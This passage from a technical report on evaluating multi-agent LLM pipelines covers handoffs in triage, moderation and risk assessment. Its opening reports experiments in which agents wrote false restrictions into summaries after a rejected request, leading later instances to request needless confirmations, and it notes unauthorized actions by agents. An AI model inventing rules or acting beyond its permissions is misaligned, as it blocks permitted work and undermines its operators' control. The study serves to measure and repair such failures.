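| Approval, later set | 17 of 48 | 11 of 48 | 12 of 48 | 0.63 |

The large effect on the development tasks did not carry over to the planned test. The positive follow-up result is fragile, because leaving out Qwen3-8B's results on either of two task templates raises the *p*-value to 0.096. The evidence that false approvals are harmful is stronger, but Chu decided to pool the two sets after seeing the results, and every summary that improved came from gpt-oss-20b. In the later set, the control edit reduced unauthorized actions almost as much as replacing the false approval did.

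Removing restrictions may have had a weak effect because most restrictions on the new tasks followed a rejected request. An agent asked to publish to the wrong place, was refused, and wrote in its summary that publishing needed approval. Deleting that sentence removed the false rule but did not tell the next instance where it could publish. When Chu replaced the sentence with the true permission, including the correct destination, requests for confirmation in the planned test fell from 126 to 43 of 148 runs. Similarly, deleting "probably migraine" from an assessment would not restore the missing detail about sudden onset.

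A false rule in a summary may also originate before the summary. In 46 of the 64 development cases, the agent's reasoning linked the action with approval before the agent wrote the summary. On new tasks, replacing the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the agent's instructions with a more precise one cut the share of summaries with unsupported restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3%. If repairing a handoff prevents a failure, the tester should therefore repeat the test on the inputs to the stage that wrote the handoff, including its instructions.

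## A worked evaluation for medical triage

To evaluate the triage pipeline, a tester first needs the rules that its decider should apply.

### The five levels and what separates them

The Emergency Severity Index (ESI) sorts patients with up to four questions. More than 70% of US emergency departments use it, according to *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*. The study *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* gave its models roughly this version:

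1. Does the patient need an immediate life-saving intervention, for example because she is in shock or having a seizure? If so, she belongs at level 1.
2. Is her situation high-risk, is she confused or lethargic, or is she in severe pain or distress? Any of these puts her at level 2.
3. How many different types of resource will she need, such as laboratory tests, a scan or intravenous fluids? None means level 5, and one means level 4.
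4. If she needs two or more, is a vital sign in the danger zone for her age? If so, she moves up to level 2. Otherwise she belongs at level 3. For adults, the danger zone is a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or an oxygen saturation below 92%.

Different facts therefore separate each pair of neighbouring levels, and a handoff can lose any of these facts. The examples in the last column are invented.

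| Levels | What separates them | How a handoff could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Whether she needs a life-saving intervention now | "Unresponsive" becomes "drowsy" |
| 2 and 3 | High risk, mental state, severe pain or a danger-zone vital sign | "Heart rate 118" becomes "pulse slightly fast" |
| 3 and 4 | Two or more types of resource, or one | "Blood test and X-ray" becomes "needs tests" |
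| 4 and 5 | One type of resource, or none | "Needs stitches" becomes "minor cut" |

Small details affect triage more than the table suggests. Blood and urine tests together count as one resource, but a blood test and an X-ray count as two, so a patient who "needs two tests" could be at level 3 or level 4. A heart rate of 130 is in the danger zone for a four-year-old but not for a two-year-old, so an assessment that says "young child" omits the age needed to interpret it.

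The rules don't settle every case. The second question, read literally, would put both headache patients at level 2 because both have severe pain. The woman in Note B belongs at level 3 only if a nurse judges that her usual migraine can wait. Clinicians therefore have to label the test pairs.

*Under-triage* means giving a patient a less urgent level than she needs, and *over-triage* means giving her a more urgent one. Over-triage takes staff and beds away from other patients. Under-triage can delay treatment. For bleeding around the brain, the danger in Note A, delayed treatment is associated with lower survival a year later.

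People make both errors often. Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, cite a study of more than five million US visits in which staff chose the wrong level 32.2% of the time but under-triaged only 3.3% of patients. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* cites the same study as finding that staff recognised only about 66% of high-acuity patients. The overall under-triage rate is low mainly because few patients are that ill.

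Under-triage rates also depend on the definition. Young and Matthews count every answer less urgent than the level in the hospital record. Nguyen (2026), in *Age Differences in the Discrimination and Level‐Specific Risk of Emergency Severity Index*, counts patients at levels 3 to 5 who died in hospital or entered intensive care within 24 hours. A review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found rates from 2% to 17.2% and suggests the lowest may reflect a stricter definition based on harm.

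### Tests of pipelines

Very few studies have tested a triage pipeline of the kind described here. Fernandez's study has the right design, but it reports its triage result as a 9.1% fall in embedding distance on 50 synthetic cases, not as an error rate. Gu and colleagues audited systems that answered medical questions rather than assigning urgency levels. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (2025) did predict ESI levels, using Claude models and a workflow that retrieves reference material. That study covered 2,000 cases, according to *LLM-Guided Evolution for Medical Decision Pipelines* (2026).

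The most useful evidence comes from *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, which tested small models on 353 children's records. The results below, given as shares of all cases, are for Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers' preferred model, with and without first summarising the nurse's note.

| Outcome, compared with the nurse's level | From the raw note | From the model's summary |
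|---|---|---|
| Any error | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| Over-triage | 53.4% | 31.0% |
| Under-triage | 6.0% | 20.7% |
| Level 2 patient placed at level 3, 4 or 5 | 5.4% | 11.4% |

Summarising reduced total errors but doubled the errors most likely to harm patients. This did not hold for most of the nine models tested. Under-triage of level 2 patients rose in three, one of them only slightly, and fell in the other six.

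Over-triage fell by 22 points while under-triage rose by 15. Both changes would occur if the model simply became less inclined to choose urgent levels, so the table doesn't show that Qwen's summaries lost the warning signs. A physician who compared 50 summaries with their notes judged 45 of them faithful, and most of the other five had omitted something. A reader test on the summaries could have distinguished lost facts from a changed threshold.

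The same study also tested voting among several agents, using its best fine-tuned model. Three agents with different priorities, one told to put safety first, made more errors than the single model (33.2% against 25.9%) and under-triaged more level 2 patients (10.2% of all cases against 6.3%). Adding a fourth agent to watch for abnormal vital signs and other red flags changed none of the error rates. All the agents read the same summary, so none could have noticed information missing from it.

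### Tests of single models

Single models often fail to recognise the most urgent patients. When Young and Matthews gave Gemini-3-Flash cases built from real hospital records, it put 78% of level 1 patients at level 2. Nearly 93% of its answers were still within one level of the recorded level. Triage is often scored this way, which treats placing a level 1 patient at level 2 as a small error. All six models in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* also under-triaged level 1 patients and chose mostly levels 2 and 3.

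This weakness may matter less in practice than it seems. In the children's hospital, most level 1 patients went straight to a doctor without a nurse having to choose a level. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) found that agents that talk to patients reliably escalated clear emergencies, even when the underlying model was weak. Their main fault was recommending a level of care without asking enough clinical questions. An agent can tell a patient to get emergency help without knowing whether she is level 1 or level 2.

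The boundary between levels 2 and 3 is harder for both people and models. *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* compared nurses, ChatGPT 4o and Grok 3 with a physician's judgment on 1,505 children. The physician put 129 children at level 2, and the nurses agreed on only 48 of them. Grok 3 tended to err in the other direction, moving 172 of 451 level 3 children up to level 2.

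Larger and newer tests mostly don't report results by triage level. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 39,375 real patients in Greece. DeepSeek did best, matching the physician's level 59.4% of the time, and all seven models chose more urgent levels than the physicians on average. Zhu and colleagues tested 11 models on simulated conversations based on hospital records. GPT-5.6 under-triaged 37.3% of patients and Claude Fable 5 under-triaged 41.3%.

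These results may be compatible. A model that favours the middle levels will under-triage a sample with many urgent patients and over-triage one with many mild cases. Without a breakdown by level, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the mix of patients.

*LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* also suggests that finding a red flag is easier than using it. In simulated conversations, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each found an average of 3.8 red flags with level 1 patients and 1.8 with level 5 patients. Yet four other models gave the correct level a lower probability as conversations went on. Because the two measurements used different models, they don't prove that any one model found the red flags and then failed to use them.

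The same six models did better with complete records than with full simulated conversations based on those records. Their agreement with the correct levels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.59 to 0.70 from records and 0.33 to 0.46 from conversations. A collector that turns a conversation into an orderly record might therefore help the decider, although the conversations may also have left out some information in the records.

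### Reporting a safety incident is a different task

The specification's template comes from PSEBench, a benchmark by Han and colleagues that tests decisions about whether hospitals must report safety incidents. The benchmark does not test whether a model can judge how soon an injured patient needs a doctor, so a good score is not evidence that the model can assign ESI levels.

Han and colleagues tested 15 single models on the benchmark's 5,074 cases, and each model could request more facts from a simulated records system. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with the right verdict in 95.3% of cases. GPT-OSS-120B was right in 79.0% but scored only 36.5 out of 100 for recognising when a decisive fact was missing. A triage decider needs the same ability when an assessment omits the speed of onset.

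To check their cases, the researchers had one model write each case from a list of facts and another extract the facts from the finished text. A verifier then compared the extracted facts with the list. About 5% of attempts at complete cases failed the checks. Someone testing a triage system who generates matched pairs with a model could use the same method to remove notes that lack the fact they are supposed to test.

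### The evaluation, with invented numbers

Suppose a tester has 300 matched pairs of patient notes. Each pair has a level 2 patient's note and a copy with one fact changed so that it belongs at level 3. Clinicians have confirmed both levels. The changed fact is a vital sign in 100 pairs, how quickly a symptom began in another 100, and whether the patient takes a blood thinner in the last 100.

A reader answers a factual question about each patient in a pair and *separates* the pair if both answers are correct. The decider separates a pair if it puts the first patient at level 2 and the second at level 3. All the numbers in this evaluation are invented.

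| Test | Vital sign | Onset | Blood thinner | All 300 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader, original notes | 97 | 95 | 93 | 285 (95%) |
| Reader, collector's reports | 96 | 94 | 92 | 282 (94%) |
| Reader, evaluator's assessments | 95 | 70 | 60 | 225 (75%) |
| Decider, normal pipeline | 93 | 65 | 52 | 210 (70%) |
| Decider, passthrough evaluator | 95 | 93 | 91 | 279 (93%) |
| Decider, restored warning-sign field | 95 | 92 | 89 | 276 (92%) |

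The reader fails on 15 pairs even with the original notes. The tester should read these first, because some may be badly written. The reader fails on only three more pairs after the collector's step, but on another 57 after the evaluator's, and all but one of those 57 involve onset or blood thinners. The evaluator seems to copy numbers accurately but shorten the patient's history.

From the same assessments, the decider separates 15 fewer pairs than the reader. But the decider might separate some pairs that the reader misses, so judging by the totals alone, the number of pairs in which the reader finds the fact and the decider doesn't act on it could be anywhere from 15 to 90. To find the actual number, the tester has to compare the two results pair by pair.

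#### How much the evaluator changes decisions

The most important comparison is between the normal pipeline and the passthrough control, because it measures decisions and uses the same decider in both conditions. Without the evaluator's rewriting, the decider separates 69 more pairs, a gain of 23 percentage points. Calculating an interval for this difference requires the joint results.

| | Normal pipeline separates the pair | Normal pipeline does not |
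|---|---|---|
| Passthrough separates the pair | 204 | 75 |
| Passthrough does not | 6 | 15 |

Let *b* be the 75 pairs that only the passthrough run separates, *c* the 6 that only the normal pipeline separates, and *n* the 300 pairs. The standard error of the difference is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n* = √(81 − 15.9) / 300 = 2.7 percentage points,

which gives a 95% interval of about 18 to 28 points. The calculation treats the pairs as independent, so each should come from a different patient.

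The evaluator's rewriting therefore makes the decider much worse at telling these patients apart. But the control doesn't show which part of the rewriting is responsible, because passing the report through unchanged both restores the missing facts and removes phrases such as "probably migraine".

#### What the restored field adds

In the last run, the evaluator writes its usual assessment, and a program adds one field copied from the original note, such as "Onset: full strength within a minute". The decider separates 276 pairs, so the field recovers 66 of the 69 pairs that the passthrough run gained. The missing fact explains most of the loss, and unsupported judgments in the assessment seem to do little harm once the decider has that fact. The remaining gap of three pairs is too small to interpret, because even if only those three pairs had changed, all three would change in the same direction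 by chance one time in four.

Both notes need the field, because if it appeared only for the level 2 patient, the decider could choose the right level without reading its contents. The field in the other patient's note can be "Onset: built up over a day". The field's heading should also be neutral, because the words "warning sign" might push every patient up to level 2. A placebo field with an irrelevant fact is worth running too.

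The decider still fails on 21 pairs in the passthrough run. Giving it the original notes would show whether the collector's reports cause these failures.

#### What the numbers do not show

The totals don't distinguish safe failures from dangerous ones. Suppose the normal pipeline gives both patients the same level in each of the 90 failed pairs. Its accuracy over the 600 patients is 85% whether that level is always 2 or always 3, but always choosing level 3 does ten times as much harm under the ten-to-one ratio used earlier.

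A 30% failure rate on these pairs also doesn't mean that the pipeline would fail 30% of a hospital's patients, because the tester chose patients whose level depends on a single fact. Many real level 2 patients have several warning signs, any of which might be enough for the decider. The test doesn't cover the other three boundaries, so a pipeline could do well on it and still merge levels 1 and 2.

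### What would differ in a hospital

Triage records sometimes lack vital signs. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, a study of behavioural-health visits, 4.9% of records lacked a heart rate or breathing rate. In the Greek hospital, vital signs were missing mainly when the patient clearly had a minor problem, so a model might reasonably treat missing vital signs as a sign of low urgency. That would be dangerous on a busy night when staff had no time to take them.

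Removing vital signs can make a model look better. When *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* took them out of the summaries, GPT-4o's total error fell from 57.0% to 48.4%, but the share of cases in which it placed a level 2 patient too low rose from 2.3% to 8.3%. A hospital test should therefore include a third version of each vital-sign pair, in which nobody has taken the measurement, to check whether the evaluator makes up a finding such as "vital signs normal".

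Each test note describes one moment, but a patient at level 3 may become confused an hour later in the waiting room. A tester can add a later entry to the note and check whether the new fact reaches the decider and changes the level. Models may well give that fact too little weight. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, deleting later passages of the conversation barely affected the models' agreement with the correct levels, while deleting the opening exchange about the main complaint usually lowered it. The decisive fact should therefore sometimes come late in the note in ordinary pairs too.

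The invented evaluation includes only pairs whose levels clinicians have confirmed, but a hospital must also triage patients whose levels clinicians might disagree on. When physicians reviewed 100 of the children's records, they agreed with the nurse's level in 74. Disagreement can be wider in other settings. In *From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of patients monitored at home, one clinician classified 0.8% of cases as emergencies and another 16.0%.

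The same triage level can mean different risks for different patients, even when everyone accepts the level. Nguyen found that patients aged 80 and over died or needed intensive care about twice as often as expected from the rates among patients aged 18 to 64 at the same levels. A pipeline that reproduced the nurses' levels perfectly would reproduce this difference too. Comparing the pipeline's levels with patients' later outcomes could reveal the problem, though outcomes also depend on treatment.

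The decider has only text. A nurse can also see how the patient looks, how hard they are breathing and whether they can walk, and can ask whoever came with them what happened. Young and Matthews left these observations out of their cases and describe their study as a test of assigning levels from text, not of triage itself.

A nurse who sees the woman in Note A might overrule an assessment of "probably migraine". But the nurse can't tell by looking that the woman takes warfarin, and a confident assessment might discourage the nurse from asking. Nedos and colleagues cite evidence that physicians change decisions in response to a model's advice and that wrong advice can make their decisions worse. If nurses will use the pipeline, the test should include them and give them intact assessments for some cases and damaged ones for others.

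The researchers chose the 353 children's records from about 117,600 visits because their documentation was complete. Real notes also contain abbreviations, contradictions and half-finished sentences, so a collector that performs well on clean text could lose many more than three pairs.

Tidy notes aren't always easier for a model, though. The six models' final triage levels agreed more closely with the correct ones on 50 conversations written by clinicians (0.48 to 0.63) than on the 425 simulated ones. Both sets are invented, so neither shows how the models would handle real triage recordings.

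Finally, the decisive fact may never reach the first agent. In simulated interviews by Zhu and colleagues, patients mentioned only 39.7% of the medication facts in their records. If a patient doesn't tell the collector that she takes warfarin, the decider won't know, even if every later stage preserves the transcript perfectly. To find that loss, the tester has to compare the transcript with her medical record.

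## What content moderation and risk assessment require

The tests used for triage also apply to pipelines that moderate content or assess risk, but the tester has to write much more of the specification. Triage has published questions that separate one level from the next. Content moderators apply rules that each platform writes for itself and may change at any time, and social workers and lenders estimate the chance of events that may never happen.

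### What a summary of a post can flatten

Suppose the three agents now moderate posts on a social network, and the decider can leave a post up, remove it or put someone in touch with a crisis service. The two posts in each invented pair below differ in one fact, and the summary in the last column fits both.

| Distinction | First post | Second post | Summary that fits both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat or quotation | "I know where you live." | "'I know where you live.' That's what he sent me." | Contains a threat about the recipient's home |
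| Hostile or reclaimed use | A slur, from an account that often attacks the group | The same words, from a member of the group talking to friends | Uses a slur |
| Current intent or past experience | "I keep thinking about ending my life." | "When I was nineteen I kept thinking about ending my life." | Discusses suicidal thoughts |
| Own risk or someone else's | "I'm scared I'll hurt myself. What do I do?" | "I'm scared my brother will hurt himself. What do I do?" | Asks for help with a risk of self-harm |

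Confusing the first two posts could punish the person who received the threat. Classifiers have long made similar mistakes. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) gives the example of someone who says they deleted an insulting comment and quotes the insult to identify it. A classifier that reacts only to the insulting words will flag this person, even though they removed the abuse.

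The two posts with the slur have identical wording, so the tester has to vary the context. Members of a group that a slur targets sometimes *reclaim* it, using it among themselves with pride or affection. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) asked people from such groups whether they would want a moderation model to report a post as hate speech, once supposing that its author belonged to the group and once supposing the opposite. If a handoff omits what is known about the author, the decider cannot tell which case it is judging.

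Current models handle this distinction badly even without a handoff. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts from that collection and compared their answers with the majority view of at least five community members. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the models scored between −0.10 and 0.30. WildGuard, a model built for moderation, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful, although its developers designed it mainly to check conversations with chatbots. A test in this area therefore needs the control run in which the decider reads the original post.

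### What has to travel with a post

The moderation prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) includes the policy, the content, and the account's name, bio, stated country, follower count and recent posts. If only the first agent in a pipeline reads all this, it has to pass on whatever bears on the decision. It should pass on the evidence and not just a conclusion, because a conclusion such as "the author seems to belong to the group" is hard to check without the evidence behind it.

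#### The original language

Many pipelines translate a post before judging it, so translation is another stage that rewrites the post. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had five models label about 4,500 posts in Urdu, or in Urdu mixed with English, as hateful, offensive or normal. Each model then translated the posts into English and labelled its own translations. The label changed for 15.9% of posts with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 31.6% with Qwen2.5-7B, the lowest and highest rates of the five. Depending on the model, 2.4% to 9.9% of posts were labelled normal in Urdu but hateful or offensive in English.

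These figures don't show which label was right. The last one is for models that read Urdu directly, and a pipeline that translates first may instead turn a hateful post into a harmless one in English. Kara-Isitt and colleagues found that the two open models moved posts from hateful to harmless visibly more often than the other three did. How often a label changes also depends on the translator. On a sample of 125 posts, GPT-4o changed its label for 12.0% when Google Translate supplied the English and for 24.8% when the open translation model NLLB-200 did.

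Translation can still be the better option. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) suggests that it helps most when nobody has trained a suitable classifier for the original language. But *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can introduce or hide toxic content. The handoff should therefore include the original text and its language along with the translation. A tester can then give the decider both versions and see whether its answer changes.

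#### The version of the policy

*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) points out that a platform that puts its rules in a prompt can change its moderation by editing one sentence. Chance and Chang tested such an edit on ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model that estimates the probability that a post violates a written policy. Adding a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation lowered that probability by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for hostile ones. The F1 score for finding reclaimed posts, which balances missed posts against false detections, rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

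The model could have scored higher without learning to tell reclaimed posts from hostile ones. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a model that called every post reclaimed would score 0.74. Chance and Chang conclude that the edit made the model more lenient toward both kinds of post. The model may have improved slightly, since the probability fell twice as far on average for reclaimed posts, but on average hostile posts also became more likely to get through.

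The verdict "violates the hate speech policy" can be true under one version of the policy and false under the next. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes using models to summarise evidence for human reviewers and to help with appeals. A reviewer who receives only that verdict cannot tell which rule the system applied, so the handoff should name the policy version and clause and quote the words at issue. A tester can check this by running the same post under two versions of the policy. The verdict should change if the relevant clause has changed, and stay the same if only an unrelated clause has.

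### Moderation by several agents

In *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026), one agent describes an image in structured fields, and a second applies the user's filtering rules to the accompanying text and that description instead of the image itself. The first agent may only describe what it sees, which discourages it from adding a verdict. But an agent that does not apply the rules may not know which details they depend on. If a photograph shows a woman holding up a threatening letter she has received, "handwritten note containing a threat" would be an accurate description, but it would omit that she is showing a threat she received rather than making one.

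Other systems let several agents discuss the same post. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) tested this with six pairs of models on a hate speech dataset. When both agents always read each other's reasoning and revised their answers, the F1 score was on average 3.3 points lower than the better agent's alone, but it was 4.8 points higher when they did so only after disagreeing. One plausible reason is that discussion gives agents that already agree more chances to abandon a correct answer than to correct a wrong one.

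Disagreement among agents can be worth passing on. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave 1,000 posts to five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, each told to emphasise a different concern, such as harm, context or free expression. They scored each post by whether the agents agreed and how similar their written reasons were. This score correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among human annotators, compared with 0.34 for a score based only on how the agents' votes split.

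Wawer and Chudziak suggest that when agents give similar reasons for opposite conclusions about a post, the disagreement may indicate a conflict of values, and a person should review the post. The correlation is modest. Similarity is also measured with embeddings, so agents that argue opposite sides in the same vocabulary could appear to reason alike. Even so, a handoff that contains only "remove, by majority vote" omits a signal that a reviewer could use.

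### A self-harm screening system in which every agent reads the original

Karnam and Joshi (2026), in *Reliable Self-Harm Risk Screening via Adaptive Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested a chain of three agents, or *nodes*, that each receive the original text rather than a summary. The nodes are called worker, risk and legal, after the stages of review in a hospital. Each node answers "safe", "unsafe" or "escalate". The first two answers end the process, while "escalate" sends the text to the next node. If all three nodes escalate, a clinician decides.

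A node calls Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly and estimates how often the model gives each label. The node eliminates a label when the plausible range for its frequency falls entirely below the leading label's range. If only one label remains, the node returns it. If several remain when the node has used all its allowed calls, it escalates.

One test used 161 chatbot replies from AEGIS 2.0, a safety benchmark. The counts in this table are derived from the published rates, which exclude replies sent to a clinician.

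| Result | Worker alone, one call | Three nodes, one call each | Three nodes, up to 100 calls each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe replies flagged as unsafe | 7 of 44 | 5 of 44 | 4 of 42 |
| Unsafe replies passed as safe | 32 of 113 | 33 of 114 | 32 of 113 |
| Sent to a clinician | 4 | 3 | 6 |

Karnam and Joshi emphasise the fall in false alarms from 15.9% to 9.5%, a difference of three replies. The 95% intervals overlap widely (8% to 29% and 4% to 22%). The system cleared only one more safe reply than the worker alone, 38 instead of 37, and sent two more to a clinician. Repeated sampling took 80 to 90 calls per text on average. With a budget of 10 or 50 calls per node, every text went to a clinician.

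The design avoids the failure in the triage pipeline because each node reads the text directly and doesn't rely on the previous node to pass on the facts it needs. But the worker's "safe" label is final, so the risk and legal nodes never see the dangerous texts that the worker passes. All three nodes also use the same model, so they probably miss many of the same dangerous texts. A tester could run the risk and legal nodes on everything the worker called safe to see whether they catch any of its misses.

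More sampling doesn't reduce these misses, which stayed at about 28% in every condition that produced answers. Karnam and Joshi prove that, with high probability, a node either returns the label the model gives most often or escalates. If the model calls a dangerous text safe nine times out of ten, repeating the question only makes the node more likely to return the wrong label. They also prove that errors from sampling grow very slowly as cases accumulate, but this result doesn't cover errors the model makes consistently, so doubling the number of dangerous texts would still roughly double the misses.

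Some of the misses may be labeling errors. Several of the chatbot replies labeled unsafe were appropriate refusals. In a second test with 250 Reddit posts, a post counted as unsafe if it came from the forum SuicideWatch, and every working version of the system missed the same 5 of the 50 posts from that forum. Two of those writers explicitly denied any intention to kill themselves, and one was a caregiver asking how to help someone else. Labeling posts by forum combined a writer's own risk with someone else's, so a system lost marks for distinguishing the two.

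*Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026), an earlier study of a similar system, shows how the treatment of referrals can change the result. It reported that accuracy on 112 chatbot replies rose from 70% with one agent to 88% with several. Referrals to people fell from an average of 17.2 per run to 0.2, while wrong labels fell only from 15.0 to 12.2. The accuracy figure counts a referral as a failure, so most of the gain came from answering cases that the single agent had referred to a person. Unsafe replies passed as safe rose from 0.2 to 1.0 per run, but these numbers are too small to interpret. The paper calls these misses "false positives", which matters when comparing the two studies.

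### Why a risk category is not enough

In risk assessment, a system often needs to preserve a number. Suppose a council offers home visits to older people at risk of a serious fall. One woman has a 5% chance of a serious fall in the next year and another has a 35% chance, but the evaluator describes both as at "moderate" risk. The council has 200 such people, half at each risk level, and enough staff to visit 100. A visit halves a person's risk.

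| What the decider knows | Who gets a visit | Falls prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk | The 100 people at 35% | 17.5 |
| Everyone is "moderate" | 100 people at random | 10 |
| The risks in reverse order | The 100 people at 5% | 2.5 |

The category "moderate" doesn't show which of the two women is at higher risk, and a number might not either. Of the 200 people, 40 would fall without visits, so the evaluator could give everyone a risk of 20%. That figure would be *calibrated*, meaning that 20% of the people given a 20% risk fall, but it would be no more help than "moderate" in choosing whom to visit.

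Risk estimates can also preserve the correct order without being calibrated. If the evaluator reported 10% and 70%, the decider could still rank the two women correctly. But if the council's rule were to visit everyone above 8%, it would visit people whose true risk was only 5%. The risk that "moderate" corresponds to also depends on which people are given that label. In a district with 90 people at 5% and 10 at 35%, all labelled "moderate", the label would correspond to an average risk of 8%, so a decider that had learned its meaning in one district would be wrong in the other.

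The decider may also need to know how firm an estimate is. Two people might both have an estimated risk of 35%. The council has a complete record for the first, but nobody has noted whether the second lives alone. His risk is 65% if he does and 5% if he doesn't, and both are equally likely. One phone call could change the decision about him, but the decider can't tell that from the 35% alone.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, describe the general problem that an agent that narrowly prefers one option may pass on exactly the same message as an agent that is nearly certain of it, so the next agent trusts both equally. They argue that a confidence score is only a partial remedy because it does not show where the doubt comes from, and propose also sending some of the model's hidden states. For the council, a sentence such as "depends on whether he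 lives alone, which is not recorded" would identify the doubt in a form that a tester can read.

#### Confidence from several agents

A confidence score and a risk are different probabilities. "Moderate, 90%" could mean that the agent is 90% sure of the category, but a hurried reader might take 90% for the chance of a fall. In *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained agents to give each answer a confidence score, the probability that it is correct, and trained the next agent to use that score. Accuracy and calibration both improved on questions that required searching or reasoning, and altering the score changed what the next agent did. Those questions have answers that a program can check during training, but a case record usually has no such answer.

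A system that combines calibrated agents can still be miscalibrated. If two agents each give 80% to the same answer, multiplying their odds, as with the three sensors, gives 94%. That is too confident when both have read the same case note or each other's reasoning. Elahi and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the combined log-odds by a factor fitted to data. The factor was below 1 in 118 of 120 settings, with a median of 0.65. Applying the median factor to the two agents' combined log-odds would give 86% instead of 94%. Testers should check the calibration of the final number even if every agent has passed on its own.

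A tester can check whether a handoff preserves all this by giving a reader the messages about two people and asking who is at greater risk, what each person's risk is and which missing fact would change the answer most. Even a perfect score would not settle what the council should do, because the threshold for a visit depends on its cost and on who else is waiting. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) makes the more general point that a calibrated risk does not determine a single right action for an agent.

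### Summaries that describe equal need differently

A pipeline can also fail by creating a distinction. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested for this using real records of 617 older people receiving care in London. A model produced a male and a female version of each record, and a program checked that the two matched sentence by sentence except for words such as "man" and "woman". Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths.

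Llama 3's summaries of men and women did not differ significantly, but those by Google's Gemma did. Gemma used 4.7% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health for men than for women. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women. In one pair of summaries, it wrote that the hospital treated the man for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "subsequent health complications".

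The totals for whole topics look more precise than they are, because the test treats words from the same record as independent. The results for single words are more reliable, since they also had to hold when Rickman compared summaries of the same record. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the study did not test whether the wording changed anyone's care. Even so, a social worker deciding whom to see first could reasonably conclude from these summaries that the man was more seriously ill.

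Most of the difference came from omission. Rickman searched the summaries for diagnoses that the records did not contain and found only 18 cases across all four models, so nearly every summary would have passed a check for invented facts. As with the two headache notes, a reader can see the problem only by comparing the two summaries.

A summary can also create a distinction by including more about one person. BART, an older model, wrote almost the same summary for the male and female versions of one record, but only the woman's said that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs". A decider could treat that as a reason to doubt what she says she wants. Even if the sentence came from the record, it applied equally to the man.

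Testers need two error rates from their matched pairs: how often the pipeline treats people alike when they should get different decisions, and how often it treats people differently when they should get the same one. A general measure of how much the summaries differ could rise as the second error rate got worse. Running the pipeline repeatedly on unchanged records would show how much of the second rate is due to chance.

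Checking early matters for catching unsupported additions as well as lost information. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) planted 346 false statements in a pipeline of four agents: a researcher, an analyst, a writer and a reviewer. A GPT-4o judge detected 72.0% of them in the researcher's output but 50.9% in the reviewer's. An unsupported remark about someone's judgment may also be easier to spot in the first summary than in a polished recommendation.

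### Decisions without a known right answer

The council cannot score a prediction about falls in the next year until that year is over. By then, a developer may well have changed the model or the prompt, so each record has to include the versions used. People assessed last month have had little time to fall, and counting those who haven't fallen yet as "no fall" outcomes would make the predicted risks look too high.

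Some decisions prevent anyone from observing the outcome. A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Suppose that 100 applicants have a 5% chance of default and another 100 have a 35% chance, and a summary describes all of them as "moderate". A loan officer who meets the applicants approves 80 from the first group and 20 from the second. Eleven of these 100 loans default, so the lender would infer from its records that "moderate" means a risk of 11%. The true figure is 20% for all 200 applicants and 29% for those the officer turned away. A pipeline that relied on the 11% without the officer's judgment would approve far too many bad loans.

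Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If the council visits everyone with a 35% risk of falling and each visit halves the risk, only 17.5% will fall, and a correct estimate will look twice as high as it should have been. When a platform removes a threat, nobody learns whether the writer would have acted on it. A lender could approve a small random sample of borderline applicants to see how many repay, but a crisis service can't withhold help at random from people it believes to be in danger.

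The handoffs can still be tested in all these cases. A tester can check the assessment against the record on the same day to see whether it kept the difference between 5% and 35%, or the fact that a man lives alone, without waiting to see who falls. Judging whether the original estimate was any good still requires outcomes. Where informed people disagree about a post, as where clinicians disagree about a level, the tester can score whether the pipeline reported the disagreement and sent the post to a person, but not which way it decided.

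## Setting pass criteria and repairing a stage

Before the test, clinicians and managers should judge how much harm it would do if an evaluator lost a distinction. Without that judgment, a tester who finds that the evaluator loses the distinction in 3% of cases may not know whether to block its release.

### Setting a limit for each distinction

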